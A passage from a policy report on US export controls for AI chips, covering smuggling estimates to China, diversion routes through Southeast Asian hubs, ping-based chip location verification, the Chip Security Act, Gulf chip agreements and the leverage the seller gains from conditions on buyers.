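| Grunewald, November 2026 | Smuggled and remotely accessed chips | No separate figure for smuggling | Almost half |
| Juniewicz, September 2026 | Gap in trade with Malaysia, 2024–25 | Up to 107,000 H100s | Up to 6% |
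| Epoch AI, April 2026 | All smuggling through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 19% to 57%, median 35% |
| CNAS, June 2025 | Smuggling in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Median equal to about 8% of the 2025 total |

The CNAS share is low partly because it compares one year's smuggling with China's total stock a year later. The estimates are more compatible than they look. If Epoch AI's median is right, the Malaysian trade gap could account for about a sixth of the smuggled chips, and the rest could have taken other routes or crossed the border undeclared.

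Epoch AI's median estimate, that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's computing power, is the most useful figure because the institute gives a range and separates documented chips from estimated ones. The true share could easily be half as large or one and a half times as large. Even at the low end, smugglers supplied nearly a fifth of China's computing power, far more than a few dishonest dealers could carry by hand.

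### Weak allies or busy trading hubs

Judging by the public cases, a country's alliances are a poor guide to the risk of diversion. Countries with weak ties to Washington do not account for most of those cases.

| Place | Tie to the United States | Role in the reported cases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | — | Source of smuggled chips | Guilty pleas in Texas |
| Japan | Treaty ally | Front company that bought servers for Megaspeed | Allegation by US prosecutors |
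| Thailand | Treaty ally | Home of companies added to the Entity List | BIS decision, not a conviction |
| Singapore | Partner | Home of Megaspeed and of firms accused of server fraud | Charges and continuing investigations |
| Malaysia | Partner | Destination of servers from Singapore | Trade gap and continuing investigations |

Singapore and Malaysia are busy trading hubs, where a shipment of servers attracts little attention. Quartz reported that Malaysia's imports of advanced chips rose by more than 3,400% in early 2025. Most of the additional chips may have gone to real data centres, but the increase also gave smugglers more shipments to hide among.

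Japan satisfies nearly every criterion for trust, but if the prosecutors are right, the smugglers used a Japanese company, possibly because it would look harmless. The American cases are more extreme, since a buyer inside the United States does not need an export licence until the chips leave the country.

The export rules also influence which routes smugglers choose. None of the four foreign countries in the table was on the country-based licence list when the alleged diversion took place. Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia were on the list, and neither appears in the major public cases. Licensing may have worked, or those countries may simply have been less convenient for smugglers and bought fewer chips, so their absence is weak evidence about whether their companies are trustworthy.

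The public record is also a biased sample of diversion cases. American prosecutors can most easily investigate American sellers, and reporters tend to look where others have already found something. A diversion route through a country with few journalists might not appear in the record.

This limited evidence suggests that smugglers divert chips through trading hubs, whether or not they are allies, and through places where a front company can buy chips without a licence. That supports closer checks on companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but gives no reason to expect diversion through Brazil. It also suggests that smugglers may turn next to countries that still need no licence, including Japan, because since November they have had more reason to place orders there and lie about where the servers will go.

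## Checking that chips stay where they were sold

Shipping papers show where an exporter meant AI chips to go, but BIS needs other evidence to learn whether they are still there a year later. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' reports of their own violations, and visits to buyers abroad. Only a visit lets an official see whether a particular server is where it should be.

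### Sending an inspector

BIS calls these visits end-use checks. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, some take place before BIS decides on a licence and others after the goods arrive. In both cases, BIS collects information about the export, a US official visits the foreign company, and BIS analysts receive a recommendation about the company. At a data centre, the official can compare serial numbers with shipping records and see whether the servers work.

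The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no police powers abroad, so a company or its government can refuse a visit. BIS can respond by putting the company on its Unverified List, which bars exporters from using licence exceptions to supply it, and can later add it to the Entity List. Validated end users are less free to refuse because they agree to inspections in advance, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

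In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS completes well over 1,000 end-use checks a year, on everything from aircraft parts to machine tools, so each officer may manage about 100. BIS does not publish a count of foreign sites with AI chips. If one officer's region had 300 such sites, visiting each once would take three years and leave no time to check other goods. Congress has since increased BIS's budget, but a few more officers would make little difference.

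A lack of inspectors limits checks more than a lack of money does. If an officer abroad costs $500,000 a year and completes 100 checks, each check costs $5,000, which is very little for a site with $300 million worth of chips. BIS could make large buyers pay for accredited outside inspectors, as it planned to do for security assessments in 2025.

An inspector does not have to examine every server. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing or fake and the inspector tests *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

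1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of a site's servers are missing, testing 20 at random gives an inspector an 88% chance of finding that some are gone. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 18%, and the inspector would have to test about 300 for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well against an operator who has sold a large part of a site, but poorly against one who sells a few machines at a time.

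The inspector also has to test the servers, not just count them, because of the dummy servers alleged in the New York case. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that nuclear inspectors make random visits as well as scheduled ones, because a site that knows the date can move incriminating objects beforehand. An operator with a month's notice could also borrow servers from another site.

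### Timing a chip's reply

An inspector sees a site for a day, but a chip can report over the internet every week. The most promising method is ping-based location verification, which works as follows:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The H100 already has such a key, which Nvidia uses to prove that a chip is genuine.
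3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than the network allows:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

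Timing a chip's replies to a server is a location check that is hard to cheat, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The chip can therefore appear farther from the server than it is, but not closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges the method harder to falsify than GPS, though much less precise.

The location check only has to be precise enough to show that the chips are not in China. The table gives the approximate distance from the chips to the nearest part of the Chinese mainland or Hainan island, assuming a server in the same city as the chips.

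| Chips and server | Distance to China | Fastest possible reply from China over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Fortaleza, near Brazil's port of Pecém | 12,000 km | 120 milliseconds |
| Abu Dhabi | 2,400 km | 24 milliseconds |
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 180 km | 1.8 milliseconds |

Each millisecond of reply time adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore therefore rules out China, but the same reply to a server in Bangkok does not. Even a very fast reply to a server in Taipei might not rule it out. The reply time includes any time the chip takes to compute the signature. A slow or roundabout connection also lengthens it, which can make an honest operator's chips look as if they might be in China. More servers near the data centres would reduce such false alarms.

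The formula also assumes ordinary fibre. Radio links and some newer cables carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip replying within 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away.

### What timing cannot detect

A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key could put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia and have that computer answer the location checks while the chip is used in Shenzhen. Extracting a key should be difficult, but a smuggler with millions of dollars' worth of chips, or a government helping one, has good reason to try.

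It is much easier to keep the chip from replying at all. But chips that are broken, in a warehouse, on a ship or on a network cut off from the internet also cannot reply, so a missing reply is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. Investigators need to know who should have the chip, so CNAS recommends requiring companies to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where chips are from checks on who uses them and for what. Timing-based checks help only with location, so a chip in Johor that a Malaysian company rents to a Chinese developer will pass them.

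*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the main methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It favours timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only those two methods met all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, inventory software and GPS were among the methods that failed on security.

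The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The number of scenarios makes the ranking more convincing, but the results still depend on assumptions about how smugglers behave, and nobody has good data on that.

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". BIS would also have to pay people to investigate chips that stopped responding, which could easily cost more than the servers that send the messages.

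### What Nvidia has built

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) reports that the timing method has been demonstrated on H100s. This shows that existing chips can use the method, but it provides little evidence about the false-alarm rate across thousands of chips or how well the system would resist an operator who wanted to cheat. Officials would learn more from a trial at several data centres, with a team paid to defeat the system.

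Nvidia has released its own software, Fleet Intelligence. The company announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, and it could indicate which country the chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). At the time, Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told senators that the company had deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

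When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, customers could choose whether to install it. An honest cloud company might install it because it also helps find faulty chips, but a smuggler would leave it out. The software could become a serious check if Nvidia made it a condition of sale or warranty and told BIS when chips stopped reporting. Huang also told the committee, correctly, that no company could stop smuggling alone, but Nvidia could set those conditions without waiting for a law.

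### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks mandatory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require sellers of advanced chips to verify where the chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections would qualify, so the department could satisfy the law without requiring timed replies.

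The department would also have a year to make companies report signs of tampering and chips whose location they could not confirm. The original bill had allowed 180 days for both steps. A study of stronger mechanisms would be due after two years, and the department would then have two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 on those terms, basic checks might not begin until December 2027, and stronger ones might not begin until the end of 2030. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

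That last choice is the weakest part of the March text. Without such a record, nobody can tell a missing chip from one that its owner has properly sold. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so this gave the act a much better chance of passing than it had alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text includes new requirements for businesses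 to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. The bill is not yet law, and negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

### Back doors and buyers' trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, says in Newsroom America that Nvidia's own staff responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account, and Foster has an interest in promoting the bill. But the demonstration on H100s supports his claim that tracking is feasible. The association has a stronger case that the requirements are untested, at least for a system covering every exported chip.

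Buyers may worry less about whether location checks are feasible than about what else the software can do. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, which give outsiders hidden access, or kill switches, which turn chips off remotely, and argued that building them in would help hackers. The episode gave China a reason to steer its companies towards domestic chips, so Beijing's complaint was partly self-interested. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the American bills again, this time as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

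Timing a chip's replies doesn't require a back door or a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says the software would confirm a chip's approximate region without showing what models it trains or what data it processes. It adds that operators already collect more revealing information about each chip, such as power use and temperature.

That reply is sound but incomplete, because reporting to a foreign government differs from an operator taking its own measurements. Marketplace (2025) quotes a critic who thinks many buyers would rightly be uncomfortable with that level of surveillance. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta also has to trust that Nvidia's next software update will not add something worse. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia treats tracking and back doors as one problem because both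 could make foreign customers stop trusting it.

Some designs would require less trust. CNAS proposes letting owners prove that a chip is not in China without revealing where it is. CSET proposes that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, so that neither Nvidia nor the US government would control the system directly. Publishing the software's code would let buyers check what it sends.

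The chips in a data centre could also keep confirming that they are still connected to one another. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says that a thief would have to move the whole "neighborhood" together. This method would be less intrusive, and good at catching an operator who sells a few servers. It would not detect someone shipping the entire cluster to China, so it also needs at least one timed reply to establish the group's location.

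### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Unlike BIS, local officials can open a crate at the port, search an office and arrest its owner. How useful these powers are depends on what local law forbids.

Malaysia began requiring permits for US-made AI chips on 14 July 2025. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting the chips or moving them through the country. If an exporter has no permit, Malaysia can act under its own law without proving a violation of US law. The requirement also gives investigators a record to compare with customs data, though Malaysia's inquiries have not yet reached a public conclusion.

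Checking whether the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures has narrowed since July 2025 would be a better test of the permit requirement than counting permits, because smugglers do not apply for them. If the gap has narrowed, the requirement may be deterring smugglers, although they may only have moved to another route.

Singapore has gone further by prosecuting server cases, and the first three defendants appeared in court in February 2025. The charges rest largely on false statements to suppliers about who would use the servers, so they would not cover a company that diverted servers without lying. The prosecutions have exposed how servers moved through the country and may make other middlemen more careful, but they have not recovered the servers, which had already left for Malaysia.

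Taiwan matters because its companies build many of the world's AI servers, so its officials can act before the first shipment. In June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, and Taiwanese exporters now need a permit to supply them. The listing makes it harder for well-known Chinese companies to buy openly from Taiwanese suppliers, but it does not affect a new company in Tokyo or Bangkok with a clean record. Outsiders cannot easily measure the effect because refused permits leave little public trace.

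The governments of Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia would help more if they shared their records. Taiwan knows which servers left, Singapore knows which passed through, and Malaysia knows which arrived. Officials could use a shared list of serial numbers to find where a shipment disappeared. The United States would have to share information in return, and Singapore complains that the United States has not done so.

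### Which checks could replace a licence

Supporters of tracking say it could let more countries buy more chips. The original U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) mentioned "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partners as a possible benefit, but did not require BIS to relax any export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without verification, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which make smuggling easier.

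Location checks can reduce one kind of risk, that a dishonest buyer will divert its chips. The buyer can divert only the chips it receives before someone notices. If it receives 1,000 chips a month and an inspector comes once a year, 12,000 could disappear. If deliveries stop within a month of chips failing to reply to location checks, the loss is closer to 1,000 or 2,000. BIS could then tolerate more mistakes about buyers, because fewer chips would be lost to each one.

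To check that chips stay where they were sold, BIS would need to combine timed replies from the chips at least monthly, a register of who should have each chip, and surprise inspections when chips stop replying. It would also need deliveries to be made in stages, so that the operator always risks losing the next order.

Brazil would be the easiest of the five countries added in November to treat this way. It is so far from China that even a slow reply would show where a chip was, and BIS has shown no evidence of diversion there. Singapore and Malaysia are also far enough away, but their companies have to do more to show that they aren't diverting chips. Checks in Thailand would need quick replies and servers close to the data centres. BIS could start by extending the American companies' exemption to any operator in these countries that accepts the checks and has no Chinese parent.

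The same checks would be much less useful for a country that BIS restricts for other reasons. They cannot stop a host government from seizing a data centre, and they depend on that government letting inspectors in. Even with perfect tracking, BIS would have to decide which governments it trusted to keep letting them in after the chips had arrived.

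## What the seller asks for in return

Location checks and security rules protect the chips themselves. The US government also asks buyers for things that have little to do with any one data centre, such as investment in the United States, fewer ties to Chinese suppliers and help with American foreign policy. The best AI chips are hard to get from anyone else, which gives the government bargaining power that officials call leverage.

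### When leverage is strongest

The US government can withhold new chips, spare parts, software and favourable status. New chips matter most, because a data centre cannot open without them.

Losing access to spare parts would hurt much more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of only about 9% a year, and many faults need only a repair or a restart. Nvidia's software would also keep working without updates, though the owner would miss security fixes and eventually support for newer models.

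A country's status affects its access to much more than chips. When BIS raised the UAE's status in July, it also eased sales of satellites, military equipment and oil and gas technology, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*. BIS could reverse all of these changes.

A buyer has reason to accept a condition if:

value of what the seller can still withhold > cost of complying

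Washington's leverage depends on how much more the undelivered chips are worth to the buyer than its best alternative. Suppose a country orders 100,000 chips in four equal deliveries, and each chip is worth $10,000 more to it than the best substitute. Washington can threaten to withhold $1 billion of value before the first delivery, but only $250 million after the third. If Washington wants the country to replace Chinese equipment at a cost of $500 million, the country has reason to agree at the start but not after the third delivery.

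The seller has the most leverage before delivery, especially once the buyer has paid for the building. A 200-megawatt data centre costs roughly $2 billion without the chips, and it earns nothing until they are installed.

The seller regains some leverage as the chips age. If chips keep improving at the pace of 2020 to 2025, a site filled in 2026 will, in less than three years, have a quarter of the computing power of the same number of new chips. An owner who wants to keep up has to go back to the seller for more.

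But delivering the chips also gives the host government some leverage. Once American companies serve their customers from Abu Dhabi, the United States has more to lose from a dispute with the UAE. A threat to stop sales works only if the buyer believes Washington would give up the revenue and investment that come with them.

### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025 and announced investment and technology agreements with all three. The largest AI project was a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) says the campus will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States. G42 is working with American partners to build Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster at the centre of the campus.

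In return, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies in the country.

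Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and raised the pledge to nearly $1 trillion in November 2025. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, planned to buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Humain's chief executive has also said the company will not buy equipment from Huawei.

Approvals for the UAE came slowly. In October 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Commerce Department was holding back chips until the country settled its American investments. The first approvals that followed were reportedly for American companies' projects, not for G42. A seller should use its leverage this way, by withholding chips until the buyer meets its conditions, but the department was using it to obtain investment rather than better security.

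In November 2025, the department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Hancock notes that earlier that day, Humain had announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Humain's share of the approval was about 6% of that number.

| Country | Announced | Authorised | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus, reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; no licence for approved buyers since July 2026 | Two campus buildings, 200 megawatts in total |
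| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 chips for Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | About 27,000 chips planned in several phases from late 2026 |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | The US government has agreed to authorise that number | Agreement announced on 23 November |

Public figures for delivered chips are rare. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the UAE under earlier licences and held new licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the delivered and newly licensed chips together equal about 26,000 H100s.

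Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the first two buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus are complete. They account for 4% of the planned campus. The G42 subsidiary that built them has begun commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). Humain expects to need up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips. At that ratio, the two buildings could hold about 64,000 chips, though their completion does not show how many are inside.

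CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Aleria, another buyer in the UAE, is also planning a new data centre in the United States as part of its expansion, which fits the pattern of building in both countries.

### Qatar's agreement

Qatar waited 18 months longer than its neighbours for a comparable announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets aside up to 100,000 chips for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. If all 300,000 were GB300s, the total would be about 23 times the national cap in the AI Diffusion Rule.

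QAI's share is a third of the total, while Reuters reported a fifth for G42. American companies would therefore control most of the chips in both countries. This lets Washington count the projects both as exports and as an extension of the American cloud industry, but it leaves each host country with less computing power of its own than the headlines suggest.

The agreement includes security requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department published only this outline. Qatar signed a critical minerals deal with the United States at about the same time, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026).

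The size of these projects is easy to exaggerate. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) adds 300,000 chips for Qatar, the maximum the US government has accepted, to more than 200,000 that Nvidia's partners plan to use in Israel by 2030, but neither figure counts chips delivered.

### How much investment has arrived

The investment totals are even harder to check. The UAE promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, or $140 billion a year, which is about a quarter of its annual economic output. Qatar's partnership of "at least $1.2 trillion" is more than five times its annual output, though the U.S. Department of Commerce counts only part of it as direct investment. Governments can reach such totals by including trade, loans and projects they would have paid for anyway.

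Some of the investment is real. In October 2025, the Emirati fund MGX and its partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company, for about $40 billion. But buying an existing company does not in itself add any servers, so it should count for less than building a new data centre.

The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with equally powerful ones in the United States is a better condition because outsiders can measure it. With 200 megawatts complete in Abu Dhabi, they can look for 200 new megawatts in America backed by Emirati money. At a common estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, matching the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $250 billion.

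The UAE renewed that promise in July 2026, when BIS let G42 and other approved buyers receive chips without a licence. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says that Emirati officials approached the White House soon after the war with Iran began. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. They also indicated that G42 planned to become mainly American-owned.

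### The American AI Exports Program

Governments negotiated the Gulf agreements, while the American AI Exports Program is meant to give more countries a ready-made offer. President Trump ordered the program in July 2025 to spread American AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries, according to the Federal Register (2025).

Companies, not countries, join the programme. Each consortium of companies had to offer a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) lists hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and industry-specific applications. One consortium could in principle sell a foreign hospital system the servers, a medical model and the software that protects patients' records.

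1. The government opened applications on 1 April 2026 and closed them on 30 June.
2. It received 78 applications.
3. In November it chose 33 consortia, each built around one of 19 companies. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them.

American officials will present the chosen packages to foreign buyers. *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists faster export licence reviews and priority for federal credit as the main benefits. The programme is now called American SI Exports. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) also reports priority for export reviews.

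It is too early to say whether the programme has eased access to chips. A faster review helps only where a sale needs a licence, and it does not guarantee approval. A Thai buyer might get an answer sooner by ordering from one of the consortia, but a French buyer would gain nothing because sales to France do not need a licence based on destination. Several of the named companies mainly sell software, so their success would be little evidence of a better supply of chips.

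The programme also requires little of the buyer beyond choosing American products. Before the government chose the consortia, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would make anyway. The objection is fair, because if Microsoft would have sold the same service to the same customer, the government has spent its credit and its officials' time without gaining influence. The programme would do more good in countries that private companies consider too small or risky.

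### What Pax Silica members undertake

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that co-operate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, names seven founders in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, including the EU. The European Commission signed on the EU's behalf in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

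The *Pax Silica Declaration* sets no membership test. Members express support for safer investment, fewer "excessive dependencies", trusted data centres and cooperation in protecting sensitive technology. They say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of AI technology, but they promise no quantity of chips, no deadline and no exemption from US export rules.

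On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. The nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The signatories agreed on a "common understanding" of which technologies need protection and proposed five working groups on policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026).

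Some benefits of membership are practical. The National (2026) describes a planned platform, Pax Pass, for members that ship valuable AI products through Panama. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Such schemes can make shipping faster, but exporters who need a BIS licence must still get one before they ship.

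### Singapore tests the value of membership

Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee easier access to chips. Singapore had been a founding member for almost a year when BIS announced that exporters would need licences to send AI chips there. The announcement came the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.

The other signatories also provide little evidence that membership is valuable. Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were all in A:5 before Pax Silica existed. The agreements with the UAE and Qatar grew out of the May 2025 talks, seven months before the group began. Qatar completed its deal eight days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, so membership may have helped, but Qatar's investment and its long military relationship with the United States are at least as likely to explain the deal.

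Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded by offering to help the United States check companies in the country. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Wong was less worried about chips that Singapore only handles on paper. The country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics but used only 1% of the chips. Most of the rest went directly to other countries. The licence requirement may therefore affect a small part of the trade recorded in Singapore's name, but that part includes the chips local companies want to use.

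On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. According to Tham, the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access. A good relationship helped Singapore get a meeting quickly, though it had not prevented the restriction.

Wong's offer was also a smaller concession than it may appear. Singapore had already let BIS inspect Megaspeed in June 2025, and Wong repeated that the country does not enforce other governments' export controls. To meet the American concern fully, Singapore would have to make diverting AI chips an offence under its own law.

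### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

Washington can also penalise countries that refuse. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export control status. Foreign companies and people involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

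Action against one company is the most credible of these threats, because BIS has often used it and it does limited damage to others. New licence requirements are also credible, since BIS had just imposed them on five countries. A downgrade would hurt the UAE or Singapore more than a country already in one of the D groups.

Import restrictions could be by far the heaviest penalty. The United States buys tens of billions of dollars of goods from Malaysia each year, many of them electronics. But American companies need those goods, and Malaysia packages and tests a large share of the world's chips. US law lets the president restrict imports from people who violate national security export controls, but action against a whole country would probably need a different legal basis.

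The threat is also vague, because BIS has not defined "tolerance" or said what a government must do to avoid punishment. A government might fail to stop smugglers because it supports them, because it lacks inspectors, or because it did not receive information it asked for, which Singapore says happened to it. A clear standard, such as answering a request for shipping records within 30 days, would give governments a requirement they could meet.

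### Has any buyer changed its policy?

G42 is the strongest example of the seller's leverage. BIS announced a licence requirement for AI chip exports to the UAE in October 2023. Two months later, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By early 2024 it had also sold its investments in Chinese companies. G42 had strong commercial reasons to prefer American technology, but the timing and Xiao's explanation suggest that access to chips mattered.

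The UAE had responded differently to an earlier US request, made during talks over F-35 fighters, to remove Huawei from its mobile networks. In December 2021 it suspended those talks and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. Its main phone companies kept their Huawei equipment. This fits the simple rule above, because the UAE had another supplier of fighters and replacing national phone networks would have cost far more than replacing one company's servers. The comparison is not exact, since the F-35 dispute also involved price and limits on how the UAE could use the aircraft.

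Malaysia is probably another example. It introduced its export permits for AI chips ten days after Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Washington was drafting restrictions on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand. Since Malaysia still ended up on the November 2026 list, other governments may conclude that such concessions only delay restrictions and don't secure lasting access.

The evidence is weaker for larger political changes. The UAE helped the United States against Iran, but it had reason to do so without any promise of chips, because Iranian missiles and drones already threatened it. Saudi Arabia has accepted American terms for Humain while keeping China as one of its main trading partners. So far, access to chips has led companies to change suppliers and governments to tighten procedures, but it has not clearly made a country choose the United States over China in trade or diplomacy.

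### AI safety rules as a condition

The seller could also ask buyers to regulate AI itself. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, proposed this in 2024 in *Chips for Peace*. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, member countries would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and working together to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. Control over chips would support all three commitments, because members could supply one another and refuse countries that rejected the safety rules.

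The main argument for this is that a dangerous AI system could harm people far beyond the country that built it. A buyer in a friendly country could pass every check on location, ownership and diversion and still train such a system on its chips.

Compliance with safety rules would be harder to verify than the location of a chip. Inspectors would need to know what developers train, how they test it and whether they report the results honestly. The United States would also have to accept comparable rules, or other members would see the arrangement as another way to protect American companies.

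Control over supply can also fail, as it did with nuclear fuel. The United States agreed in 1963 to provide fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress required buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India refused, and the American condition failed because France was willing to sell without it and took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s.

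A bill introduced in 2026 would link exports to safeguards much more abruptly. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would pause construction of AI data centres in the United States and ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable protections. Few countries have such laws, so the ban would affect close allies as well as rivals. The bill has not become law.

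The present administration is moving in the opposite direction. Nearly three dozen countries have signed a Pax Silica declaration that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration does not make chip sales depend on weak rules, but a government that hopes for better access to chips can see which approach Washington prefers and may hesitate to adopt strict safety laws.

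### Hedging and the price of access

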